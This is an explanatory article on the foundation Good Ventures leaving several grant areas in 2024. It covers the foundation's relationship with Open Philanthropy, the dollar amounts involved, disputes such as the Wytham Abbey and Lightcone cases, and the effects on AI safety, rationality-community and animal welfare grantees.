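# Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawal from some grant areas and its effects on AI safety organizations

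## Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and the groups that relied on them

Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. In June 2024 it announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", meaning parts of the larger areas it supports, and that by default it would enter no new ones. It did not publish a list of the closed areas, but grantees and commentators worked out that they included the community around the website LessWrong, research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and some AI policy work on the American right.

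Open Philanthropy finds, investigates and recommends grants, and Good Ventures, a separate organization, decides whether to fund them. Much of the argument about the withdrawal was mistaken because people treated the two as one organization.

### The founders and their adviser

Moskovitz left Facebook to start Asana, which makes software for managing work. Tuna was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal when they met on a blind date in 2009. A year later they signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. At 25, Tuna was the youngest signatory, according to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), which put the couple's fortune at $20 billion.

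Moskovitz and Tuna intend to give away well over half of their fortune. In *Our Story*, they promise to keep going "until we've moved the last dollar out the door", and a press profile collected in Good Ventures' *Giving away a Facebook fortune* reported that they wanted to return most of the money to society in their lifetimes. Giving away a fortune that size means choosing recipients for hundreds of millions of dollars a year for decades.

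Good Ventures has no full-time staff. It relies on Open Philanthropy and on GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities with strong evidence behind them, for work that most foundations hire people to do. The arrangement grew out of Tuna's first years in the job, when she interviewed hundreds of people about philanthropy. Most told her to follow her passions, which the couple did not find very helpful. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, instead told them about iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability that iodized salt prevents very cheaply. In a June 2012 post that Open Philanthropy later republished on its site, Karnofsky wrote that GiveWell and Good Ventures were unusual in wanting to do as much good as possible and being willing to consider any cause to do it.

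GiveWell and Good Ventures started the Open Philanthropy Project together. According to GiveWell's memo *The Open Philanthropy Project* (2015), GiveWell employed the researchers, and Good Ventures reviewed their work and made the decisions. Tuna approved grants herself or sent large ones to her grants team or board. The project became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), explained that it stayed separate from Good Ventures largely because it had always hoped to advise many donors, although even in 2024 other donors supplied only about 15% of the funds it raised or directed.

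Open Philanthropy was not fully independent of Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists five board members for its nonprofit arm: Moskovitz, who is chair, Tuna, Karnofsky, Berger and Divesh Makan. Moskovitz, Tuna and Makan are also the three directors of the Good Ventures Foundation, so the people who could refuse Open Philanthropy's recommendations also held a majority on its board.

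### Why safety groups, forums and summer camps shared a funder

Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how their money or careers can do the most good, and then act on the answer. GiveWell is part of the movement, and Good Ventures adopted the movement's principles early. Open Philanthropy chooses causes by asking how much is at stake (importance), how little attention others pay (neglectedness) and whether a donor could make a difference (tractability). These criteria lead to an unusual mix of causes, including malaria, the caging of egg-laying hens and AI. Open Philanthropy began to fund work on AI in 2015, when, as Berger notes, few other philanthropists were paying attention to the risks.

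The rationality community is the network around LessWrong, an online forum for people who want to reason better. It overlaps with effective altruism but has its own institutions and culture, and its members were worrying about advanced AI years before most academics or companies were. Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, from December 2024, names the main organizations. Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong and a conference venue. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) works on AI risk directly. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) holds workshops on reasoning, and SPARC is a summer program for mathematically gifted high school students.

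Open Philanthropy's capacity building program funded courses, career coaching, mentorship, events and media for people who might go on to work on catastrophic risks. The rationale was that the AI safety field had very few people, so finding and training more of them might do as much good as paying for research. The program could cover a forum where future researchers met, or a camp where they first heard arguments about these risks as teenagers. The results of such grants are hard to measure, so the organizations that receive them depend heavily on funders who already believe in their work. In *Update from Open Philanthropy's Longtermist EA Movement*, Claire Zabel, writing for the team that made grants of this kind, worried about favoring applicants with impressive numbers or credentials. She also thought she had made a mistake by not pushing harder for some promising opportunities that were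 difficult to evaluate.

### The path of a grant

In 2024, a small AI policy group was unlikely to get money by sending Open Philanthropy an unsolicited request, since Open Philanthropy told applicants that its staff expected to find most grants through their own searching and networking. Open calls, such as its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, were the exception. Under that call, a group first filled in a short form, which was supposed to take an hour at most, and could expect an answer within three weeks. If the answer was encouraging, the group spent two to six hours on a full proposal and waited up to three more weeks to learn whether Open Philanthropy would investigate it. By October 2024 the applications had overwhelmed the staff, and Open Philanthropy became more selective, warning that it would now reject some proposals it would earlier have taken forward.

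A grant investigator then took over. After a first conversation, the investigator wrote a short note for senior staff, who decided whether to pursue the idea. If they did, the investigator looked in more detail at what the group could do at different levels of funding, who else might fund it and what might go wrong. A longer write-up then went to senior staff and leadership. Their approval was still conditional, because Open Philanthropy does not control the money. Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy has been called since 2025, says it next recommends the grant to an outside funding partner, which runs its own formal approval process, including legal checks. The group was paid only after this stage, which Open Philanthropy estimated took about a month in a typical case and three to six months or more for complicated grants.

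The payment usually came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity and can then advise on its use, but the charity has the legal power to decide. Moskovitz and Tuna supply most of the money in this fund. In other cases, Open Philanthropy sent its recommendation to the Good Ventures Foundation or to an affiliated body that can support more political work. People say "Good Ventures funded it" in all these cases, which causes problems only when someone tries to add up the figures.

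Good Ventures could stop our policy group's grant by declining Open Philanthropy's recommendation, but the donors' preferences probably had most of their effect earlier. According to a description of its process that dates from about 2016 and was still online in April 2024, Open Philanthropy required both Karnofsky and Tuna, who was one of the donors, to sign off before an investigator could recommend a grant.

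Open Philanthropy still gave its program officers some discretion. Under a rule it described in March 2017, Karnofsky and Tuna had to understand and support at least half of each officer's grants. For up to 40% more, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% needed only some basic checks. A later copy of the text, in Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far*, has "senior staff" in place of the two names. Neither version makes clear whether or when Tuna stopped approving individual grants.

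A donor's preferences can also affect grantmaking before an investigation starts. Staff who know that a donor dislikes some kind of work have little reason to spend weeks investigating a grant for it, unless another donor might fund it. The 2024 form asked applicants whether Open Philanthropy could show their materials to other philanthropists, and told them that agreeing would make funding substantially more likely. By October 2025 the organization had publicly acknowledged, in Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), that it sometimes found "outstanding opportunities" that Good Ventures chose not to pursue.

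### How often Good Ventures refused

Before 2023, Good Ventures seems to have very rarely refused outright a grant that Open Philanthropy referred to it. The main source for this is Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone and so lost money in the withdrawal. In November 2024 he replied to *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, to correct what Muehlhauser considered misconceptions about the organization's grants. Habryka gave no count, but wrote that when people used to say "OP is funding X", they meant that Open Philanthropy had referred a grant to Good Ventures, and that such a referral "approximately was never rejected".

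Muehlhauser objected to a different claim Habryka had made, about grants that Open Philanthropy decided not to recommend. Habryka had said outsiders could once infer that most of its staff did not think such a grant more cost-effective than the ones they did recommend. Muehlhauser replied that this had never been true. Even the staff who worked on AI disagreed about which grants met the standard for funding, he wrote, and they had never settled the matter by majority vote. In the post that started the exchange, he had also warned that outsiders could not tell from a refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he heard were wrong.

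Habryka replied that, in long conversations up to late 2023, staff had told him it would be "very weird and extraordinary" for Open Philanthropy to reject a grant that most of them considered substantially better than average. He acknowledged that they had overstated this a bit. This claim is also weaker than his original one. Staff could often disagree about grants near the bar and still almost never reject one that most of them thought was far above it, so both men's accounts may be accurate.

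Muehlhauser, the person in the exchange best placed to know, did not contradict Habryka about the refusals, which gives Habryka's account some support. But a refusal rate near zero does not prove that the donors liked everything the staff liked. For at least part of that period, Tuna signed off before staff made a recommendation, so a grant that failed at that stage, or that nobody investigated, would not have counted as a refusal. Habryka also suspected that staff who have to stay aligned with a donor will make worse estimates of cost-effectiveness on subjects where the donor has strong feelings about reputation. He has a grievance and is guessing about other people's thinking, but the incentive he describes is real.

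In practice, Open Philanthropy's approval had meant that a grantee would get the money. Habryka now wanted people to stop saying "OP is funding X" altogether. Muehlhauser agreed and said his own team was already trying to do so.

### How much money was involved

In 2023 Good Ventures funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, including $155 million for GiveWell's top charities and related grants. Good Ventures chose only about $4 million of grants in other areas that interested it.

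The foundation's tax filings give a much lower figure. According to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, it disbursed $337.7 million for charity in the year ending June 2023 and $377.4 million in the year ending June 2024. The filings understate the couple's total giving by roughly $200 million, partly because the filing years do not match calendar years, but probably more because the filings cover a single legal entity, while much of the couple's giving passes through the donor-advised fund. The foundation's assets rose from $5.9 billion to $7.9 billion in the twelve months to June 2024, so Good Ventures was not running out of money at the time of the announcement that month.

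AI safety received a minority of the giving, though the exact share is hard to determine. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research in 2024, a pace he considered too slow in retrospect. That figure excludes AI policy and capacity building, the program closest to the forums and camps.

Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. He had co-founded the career-advice group 80,000 Hours and had just helped to allocate grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder backed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The dollar amount of Good Ventures' AI safety giving is uncertain because Open Philanthropy's estimates of the total differ widely. In its 2024 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy guessed that philanthropy aimed at catastrophic AI risk came to less than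 $200 million a year, half of which is less than $100 million. In October 2025 it estimated that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times the 2024 figure for AI safety and security. That implies a total of $450 million to $750 million, half of which is at least $225 million. The second estimate may count more kinds of work.

Todd wrote that Good Ventures often supplied 80% of the budget of organizations it was willing to fund. A second donor briefly had comparable ambitions, until the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

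## Tighter limits on grants, 2022 to early 2024

That second donor was the Future Fund of FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, mainly to reduce global catastrophic risks, a category in which it includes both AI and pandemics. When FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, told grantees they were sorry that they could not continue and offered to answer questions in their personal capacities. Berger (2024) wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that some grantees had made decisions based on money that never arrived or that they later had to return.

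Moskovitz had hoped that more large donors would follow FTX. When a forum user told him in June 2024 that two funders had never been enough, he replied that he had not thought two were enough either, "but I did think of it as momentum". He no longer felt that "tomorrow, there will be more of us". He seems to have lost this hope gradually, since in 2023 he still thought that recent history made new large funders more likely to appear. FTX had also become a liability to him. He complained that outsiders now saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's [Bankman-Fried's] worldview".

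### Less money and a higher bar

Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped, and had regained only about half of that loss by March 2024. Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, by far its highest total until then, and in March 2024 Berger put its annual giving at more than $750 million. The $750 million figure probably includes other donors' money, since it is well above what Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023.

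Open Philanthropy's reasoning implies that the collapse of FTX made Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks more valuable. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to spending in a field are logarithmic, so the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to total spending. If the expected total halves, an extra dollar does twice as much good. Berger wrote that losing the Future Fund had cut expected total spending on catastrophic risks by more than half.

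Moskovitz agreed that they should spend more. In 2023 he wrote that they were underfunding work on existential risks, partly because FTX's fund no longer existed and partly because he now expected advanced AI sooner. He added that they had also not spent their full theoretical budget the year before, so he expected this funding to rise.

But Open Philanthropy had also raised its bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness for a grant, to avoid what Berger called the "rashness and profligacy" of some giving in the FTX era. It had paused new commitments on catastrophic risks until early 2023. An internal review that began at the end of 2022 concluded that Open Philanthropy should keep the higher bar and try to roughly double its spending on these risks over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that met the bar. It could therefore reject applicants in 2023 even while planning to spend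 more.

### Wytham Abbey

The most public project to lose out under the higher bar was Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford. The Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity that housed several effective altruism projects, bought it in April 2022 as a venue for workshops and conferences. Good Ventures lists two grants, totaling £17,324,697 (about $23.2 million), to buy, renovate and run the house. If the Abbey turned out to be less cost-effective than the alternatives, the charity would sell it and use the proceeds for its other operations. None of the money came from FTX, but FTX also funded the charity, and Britain's Charity Commission investigated the charity after FTX's bankruptcy.

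Critics mocked Wytham Abbey as a castle for effective altruists. *Is it time for EVF to sell Wytham Abbey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared the Abbey's cost with the needs of small organizations that had appealed for money on the forum. A tenth of the price would have funded three of them for several years, and regional groups seemed to be having their funding cut by 40%.

Berger was co-chief executive when Open Philanthropy approved the Abbey purchase. In March 2024 he wrote that he should have objected. At the time he had thought it was not his place to stop the purchase because it was not a major risk to Open Philanthropy itself, and he had missed how much it could harm people and organizations that had nothing to do with it. He was not much bothered that the grant fell below the new bar. He argued that if a funder's old grants all still looked good after its expected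 funding had halved, it had been spending too timidly before. But he wanted a higher bar for anything that "could end up looking profligate or irresponsible" and so hurt the wider community.

By then Open Philanthropy had asked Effective Ventures to sell the venue, and its operating money was due to run out at the end of April 2024. The sale took until November 2025. The house had cost about £15 million and sold for £5.95 million, according to Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026).

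Habryka, whose own organization runs a conference venue, thought the decision was made for public relations reasons. He predicted that the house would either stand empty for a long time or sell at a large loss, and both happened. He also wrote that he would be extremely surprised if a favorable cost-effectiveness analysis could have changed the decision.

Max Daniel, who led the evaluation at Open Philanthropy, replied that cost-effectiveness had been his main reason. He had counted the money the Abbey saved for events that would have happened anyway, the extra events it made possible, and the better conversations people seemed to have there. Its running costs were clearly higher than Open Philanthropy would now pay for those benefits, even if he ignored the millions invested in the building. It would have comfortably met the bar in force before November 2022. He thought it was a much closer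 call whether the Abbey might do better in future, and he thought Effective Ventures should not keep the property as an investment.

Daniel put public relations among his ten most important considerations but outside the top three, and mundane facts such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms mattered more. His account of the Abbey itself is more convincing than Habryka's, because he did the analysis and the change in the bar is enough to explain why the answer changed.

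He also acknowledged something that supports Habryka's broader case. Had he recommended more funding, he would have expected Open Philanthropy's leaders, and possibly Tuna and Moskovitz, to scrutinize the recommendation more than usual, with a higher risk of refusal. That expectation probably affected how much time he was willing to spend looking for ways to rescue the project, even though nobody had to refuse anything.

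### Karnofsky leaves and the donors get more involved

Karnofsky stepped down as co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy in 2023 to work full-time on AI safety. Berger, who had shared the job with him since 2021, became sole chief executive that July. Moskovitz wrote that he was "excited and frankly somewhat relieved" by the change, because very few people knew as much about AI risk as Karnofsky and they were urgently needed. He also said that Berger had his full confidence.

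Emily Oehlsen took over Berger's old role, and Howie Lempel, an early employee, returned after seven years away to run the catastrophic risk teams on an interim basis. These teams were badly stretched because their grantmaking had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 while program staff had only doubled. Berger thought Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly.

Tuna approved grants herself in the early days, but she and Moskovitz had since stepped back to varying degrees. In March 2024, less than three months before the withdrawal, Berger publicly reported that Tuna in particular wanted to engage more, so some decisions that staff would recently have made on their own "will now reflect input from Cari and Dustin". He was pleased about this and expected the couple to keep deferring to staff to an appropriate degree.

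Berger cited an essay that Moskovitz posted in February 2024, *Works in Progress: The Long Journey to Doing Good Better*, as a sign of Moskovitz's renewed interest. Moskovitz described utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, as "an intellectual North Star". But he wrote that uncertainty often made it of little use to him, and that in daily life he relied on something closer to virtue ethics and on rules he would not break even for a better result. He discussed Bankman-Fried under the heading "When EAs Have Too Much Confidence".

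One reader objected that the essay blamed individuals for FTX and left out the community's failure to catch them. Moskovitz replied that the community would probably fail to catch the next scandal too, and that he had partly wanted to prepare people for that, so they would not see it as fatal to the movement.

The essay shows that he might turn down a grant even if his advisers' calculations favored it, and Open Philanthropy's whole method depended on such calculations. It does not prove that he was already planning to leave any area.

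### The refusal of Lightspeed Grants

Habryka had spent years on projects meant to bring in more funders, first the Survival and Flourishing Fund and then Lightspeed Grants. Lightcone built Lightspeed so that donors other than Tallinn could also use it to distribute money. In 2023, Lightcone asked Open Philanthropy to help pay for developing and running Lightspeed, but not for the grants themselves.

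Habryka gave this account in June 2024, in the forum discussion of Good Ventures' announcement. He dated the funding request to about 14 months earlier, or around April 2023. After six months of delays, he wrote, staff told him "out of the blue" that they would not fund anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He said they had never asked how much Lightspeed would cost, and guessed that they had either not considered it or dismissed it very early. He largely stopped working on Lightspeed, in substantial part because of this decision.

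He was more upset about what came before. Over several years, he said, Open Philanthropy's staff and people close to them had given him the impression, mostly in casual conversation, that this sort of work was a waste of time. He also held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for how dependent the field had become on one donor.

Another forum user was puzzled by the complaint. Tallinn already wanted to give, so it seemed natural for him to pay, and Open Philanthropy's money would not make the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy. Habryka conceded that leaving the costs to Tallinn was "not a crazy decision". This argument is stronger against funding the grants than against funding operations, since a small sum for operations might have attracted donors who had no other easy way to give.

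Moskovitz wrote that he and Habryka both wanted more funders, and that he was sorry to hear Open Philanthropy "may have actively dissuaded" Habryka from finding them. He added that they had recently lost valuable time, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for it. His apology does not confirm what staff said in conversations he was not part of. He also wrote that, as soon as FTX disappeared, he had become "quite fixated" on having more than one funder. If so, the fact that his advisers turned down a project with that aim within a year suggests that they did not understand his wishes very well.

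### When reputation began to matter

According to the hosts' summary of a podcast interview with Habryka in Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around "mid 2023 or early 2024". From then on, a good project with little reputational risk could still fail to get funding if the low risk wasn't obvious, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

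Open Philanthropy's assets had fallen, but it was giving more than before and planned to roughly double its spending on the risks that Lightcone worked on, so a shortage of money does not explain the change well.

The higher bar explains more, since it accounts for the Abbey and might account for Lightspeed, which had no long record of results. But Open Philanthropy raised the bar soon after FTX collapsed, well before the period that Habryka named. A general standard of cost-effectiveness also doesn't explain why the donors became more involved in individual decisions, or why Berger wanted special caution about grants that might look bad.

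Staff changes are harder to rule out, because Berger took over in mid-2023 and Habryka thinks the succession mattered. In the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy would probably be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it. He considered it harmful as it was, even setting aside the limits that came from Good Ventures, though with less confidence. Another commenter had read through about four years of grants and thought that almost all those that might help with superintelligence dated from before Karnofsky left. This is one person's judgment, and the commenter published no list, but it suggests that some of what grantees noticed was a change in Open Philanthropy's own preferences. Staff changes and donor influence also overlap as explanations, because Berger worked more closely with the donors once he was in charge.

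Early 2024 is the better supported of Habryka's two dates. He says staff assured him until late 2023 that they would hardly ever turn down an outstanding grant. In the spring 2024 argument over the Abbey, he reported that staff had told him optics had recently become a core part of their decisions. This is hearsay from someone with a grievance, but he wrote it before the June announcement, so the withdrawal did not influence his account. Berger's annual review from the same spring is consistent with that account.

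The main evidence from mid-2023 is the Lightspeed refusal. Habryka describes delay and lack of interest in that case, and doesn't mention anyone's reputation. It is also unclear how much of the later caution came from Moskovitz. Berger drew his own lesson from the Abbey, and Moskovitz objected that "PR risk" was too narrow a term for his concerns.

Moskovitz confirmed that he had tried something more limited before the withdrawal, though he gave no dates. "We started by trying to take a scalpel to the problem," he wrote. He said this had not worked because his first impression of a grant did not reliably predict how it would turn out.

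## The June 2024 announcement and the areas it closed

In June 2024, after attempts to pick out individual grants had failed, Good Ventures announced that it would leave whole sub-causes. Together, these made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It would not close any whole program, and it generally planned to keep increasing its giving in its existing focus areas. It also decided that, by default, it would not enter new causes. This ended a period of fast growth in which Open Philanthropy had added five program areas in two years, as Berger had reported in March.

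Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision and said that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it. It explained that it had stretched itself too thin. It apologized to the affected grantees, whom it had already notified, and told them that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. It acknowledged that it was very likely giving up "significant opportunities for impact" and hoped that other donors would fund some of them.

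Berger relayed the news in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on June 14. He apologized to grantees for the "negative surprise" and for Open Philanthropy's part in not anticipating it better. He named only one affected area, research on the moral interests of AI systems, or "digital minds". His staff had wanted to explore it as a possible new focus area, but Good Ventures did not plan to fund it.

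Berger also announced that Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that could draw on Good Ventures' limited bandwidth, meaning the time and attention that each area requires of its leaders. Good Ventures had not mentioned this change. Berger did not restrict it to the closed areas, so groups that worked only in other areas could also find it harder to get money.

One forum user asked whether Open Philanthropy could still do what it thought most effective. Berger replied that individual staff members had never had the final say, but that this time Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy "to weigh the costs and benefits". Habryka was confident that surveyed staff would say they expected a huge shift and could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Berger agreed with "non-trivial" and called "huge" a judgment call, which was a substantial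 concession for the chief executive to make about a cut of less than 5%.

An anonymous commenter suspected, from conversations with people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders, that some of those leaders wanted to drop the areas too, not just the donors. Staff had apparently heard "we are not doing XYZ anymore" rather than that they needed to find another donor. Berger answered that Open Philanthropy was open to funding the areas if a new donor wanted to work with it. His account is first-hand and the commenter's is hearsay, but digital minds was the only area his post had named when asking for interested donors.

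### How large the cut was

The dollar value of "less than 5%" depends on which total Good Ventures meant. The best base is probably the $575 million it gave on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023, which puts the ceiling at about $29 million a year. The ceiling would be about $33 million based on the $650 million for 2022 in Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, and about $38 million based on his later, broader total of $750 million.

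The actual sum may have been much smaller. Six of the affected grantees together account for only about $4.4 million a year. The largest is Wild Animal Initiative, which funds and does research on wild animal welfare. Its *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape* (2024) put its Open Philanthropy grant at $2 million a year. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which tries to improve the lives of farmed shrimp, had received $2 million over two years from November 2023, according to Good Ventures' *Shrimp Welfare Project*.

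The other $1.4 million consists of "exit grants", final payments to groups that Open Philanthropy is about to stop supporting. Good Ventures lists three: $200,000 to *New York University* for a program on wild animals, $180,000 to *SPARC* for the summer program, and $423,500 to the *Foundation for American Innovation*, a right-of-center think tank, for AI policy work. Open Philanthropy lists a fourth, $582,000 to FABRIC, which runs ESPR, a European camp similar to SPARC.

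If these final payments were close to a normal year's support, the six groups received less than 1% of what Good Ventures gave on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023. The sum leaves out Lightcone, several animal groups and anyone who never spoke up, so the true figure was not necessarily far below 5%. Still, withdrawing even a small amount of money caused a lot of trouble.

The $2 million a year for Wild Animal Initiative was about 0.35% of Good Ventures' $575 million, but about half of the group's own budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project's $1 million a year was less than 0.2% of the Good Ventures total. Someone from the project wrote in a November 2024 forum thread, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, that Open Philanthropy had supplied 80–90% of its funding. The limit of 10% per focus area did not protect such groups, because Good Ventures could end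 all its support for wild animals and farmed shrimp while its animal welfare program as a whole lost less than a tenth of its grants.

The percentages also leave out money that Good Ventures had not yet started to give. An area that it never opened counts as zero, even if Open Philanthropy had planned to spend millions there. Wild Animal Initiative had hoped that Open Philanthropy would increase the group's grant and help start new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception and a multi-university research consortium. The figures also omit grants that staff would now decline to recommend because of the higher bar.

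Good Ventures did not close these areas to save money. One forum user was dismayed at the thought that it was moving money from animals to AI. Another replied that the farm animal welfare budget would stay the same, and that money from the closed parts would go to other farm animal work.

### Which areas closed

Outsiders had to compile the list of closed areas. In the comments on Berger's post, one user named wild animal welfare, all work on invertebrates, digital minds and gene editing. The user thought this covered nearly everything on the animal side and referred readers to Habryka for the rest.

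Habryka later gave a fuller list on LessWrong. It included five areas that he said he knew about and three where he was only guessing that most grants had become impossible: broad public communication about AI, macrostrategy and acausal cooperation. He said Open Philanthropy had never had an active program in those three. Macrostrategy is research on the long-run course of civilization and which present choices affect it most. Acausal cooperation is a branch of decision theory about agents who cannot communicate or affect each other but might still cooperate by reasoning about each other's choices.

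| Area | Habryka's confidence | Who else named it | Confirmation from Good Ventures or Open Philanthropy | What happened to grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality community building | Known | Nobody in the first comments, which deferred to Habryka | Moskovitz wrote that he did not want to be "responsible for that community anymore" | Existing support ended |
| Moral relevance of digital minds | Known | Berger, a forum user, Rethink Priorities | Yes, in Berger's announcement | Mainly a planned area that never opened; Rethink Priorities thinks it also lost funding |
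| Wild animals and invertebrates | Known | A forum user and several grantees | Partial: Moskovitz gave insect welfare as an example of work he was not convinced by, and New York University's wild animal program received an exit grant | Existing grants ran to their end without renewal |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Known | A forum user, who wrote only "gene editing" | None found | Unclear |
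| Right-leaning political work | Known | Nobody in the first comments | Partial: Open Philanthropy said in October 2025 that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work | At least one existing grantee received an exit grant |
| Broad public communication about AI | Guess | Nobody | None found | No active program to close |
| Macrostrategy | Guess | Nobody | Partial: Open Philanthropy included it in the same October 2025 update | No active program, though Open Philanthropy had funded such work before |
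| Acausal cooperation | Guess | Nobody | None found | No active program to close |

The evidence is strongest for digital minds and the animal areas, where several grantees with no connection to Habryka reported the same thing. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, wrote in the November thread that Good Ventures had supported much of its work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates over the previous 18 months. Its claim about digital minds is weaker, because the person writing on its behalf called the loss of "significant funding" for that work a speculative estimate.

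The evidence is weakest for genetic engineering. Two people named it as an excluded area, but neither gave an example of a grant that ended or a proposal that failed. The forum user was unsure what the exclusion covered and mentioned gene editing against malaria as a possible exception.

The closure of the rationality area is well supported because Moskovitz discussed it himself. The exit grants to SPARC and FABRIC are weaker evidence because they have another possible explanation. Someone who runs Leaf, an organization for teenagers, wrote in the November thread that Open Philanthropy had adopted a policy against community-building grants focused on high school students or minors. SPARC and ESPR both serve that age group, so either that policy or the exclusion of the rationality community would have been enough to end their funding. Habryka attributes the loss of funding to the exclusion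 of the rationality community and does not address the policy on minors.

Open Philanthropy has also made "exit grants" in areas that stayed open, with one of $300,000 to Malaria No More UK and another of $69,900 to Crate Free USA, a farm animal group. The exit grant to the Foundation for American Innovation came a month after the June decision, which fits with that decision being the reason, but the label alone does not establish this. There is a separate dispute over how far right a group had to be before it lost its funding.

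### Leaving areas or excluding organizations

Habryka objected mainly to how Good Ventures applied the list. In June 2024, relying on an email he had received and on what he had heard from others, he wrote that the policy was "more of a blacklist" than a shift of money toward fewer priorities. He argued that Open Philanthropy could no longer give Lightcone a grant, even though Lightcone obviously worked on AI safety, an area Good Ventures still wanted to fund.

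Habryka later wrote on LessWrong that when a funder leaves an area, an organization that works in several areas should still be able to get money for the others. Instead, he said, a group that did any substantial work in a listed area could lose all its funding, however cost-effective its other work was. He said that multiple Open Philanthropy staff members had confirmed this to him, and that Open Philanthropy might make occasional exceptions if the listed work was only a small fraction of what a group did. He had also heard from other organizations that Open Philanthropy had strongly hinted they could lose all their funding if they started work in one of the areas.

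Habryka had asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether Lightcone's work helped with AI risk, or to evaluate it himself if he had the time. Moskovitz replied that time was "precisely the problem". He could not know all the grantees, but he felt responsible for all of them. He wrote that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed" to drop enough of the areas that were causing trouble.

He had first read the blacklist remark as an accusation of lying, and he thought this explanation reconciled the two accounts. Habryka called it a reasonable summary and would not have described the announcement as a lie, but he thought it should have been clearer about the "blacklist nature" of the policy. So the two men strongly disagreed about whether the policy was wise, but more or less agreed that it was broad and that Good Ventures had not tried to judge each group on its merits.

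Habryka named Lightcone, SPARC, ESPR and a set of Czech groups that work on AI safety and rationality community building, but these examples do not test the stricter version of his claim very well. All of them belong to the rationality community, so they would probably have lost most of their funding even if Good Ventures had left that area and done nothing else. A better test would be an organization that mostly does work Good Ventures likes but has a side project in a closed area. Habryka had heard of such cases but did not name them. He did predict that AI Impacts, a research group, might lose its funding because it wanted to think about AI sentience.

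Two animal organizations come closer to that test, and both received money after June. In November 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $114,420 over two years to the Aquatic Life Institute, which works on other aquatic animals as well as fish. That grant, listed in Longterm Wiki's *Aquatic Life Institute*, was for evaluating fish certifiers' welfare standards. In December Open Philanthropy recommended $42,054 to Rethink Priorities for a conference on fish welfare, according to Longterm Wiki's *Rethink Priorities*, despite the organization's work on insects, shrimp and digital minds.

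These grants rule out a ban on every organization that worked in a listed area. They do not refute Habryka, because both were small and paid for specific projects, whereas general support pays for salaries and rent and so helps with everything a group does. The farm animal team may also have had more freedom than the teams that dealt with AI, or the grants may have been the sort of exception staff had described to Habryka.

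Much of the disagreement probably comes from how Good Ventures defined the areas. Wild animal welfare is a subject, so a funder can stop supporting it and still pay the same researchers to study fish farms. Withdrawing funding from the rationality community meant refusing particular people and organizations, even for their work on AI safety. Readers had little reason to expect this from an announcement about "sub-causes."

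### Notice to grantees and the missing list

A forum user called Jason worried that Good Ventures was leaving too quickly. He thought that a funder that has supported a small field for years has helped make the field dependent on it, and so owes its grantees "grace and patience" as it leaves, though he did not think its past grants should bind it forever. He compared the situation to mass layoffs in the United States, where employers have to give more warning because many people will be looking for similar jobs at once. Grantees in a closed area would likewise be approaching the same few donors at the same time.

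By that standard, most of the known grantees got reasonable notice. Wild Animal Initiative's grant ran until the end of June 2026, two years after the announcement. The Shrimp Welfare Project had money until the end of 2025, and New York University's wild animal program until August 2025. FABRIC's exit grant covered about one year. None of these groups reported that Good Ventures took back money it had promised, as happened to some FTX grantees.

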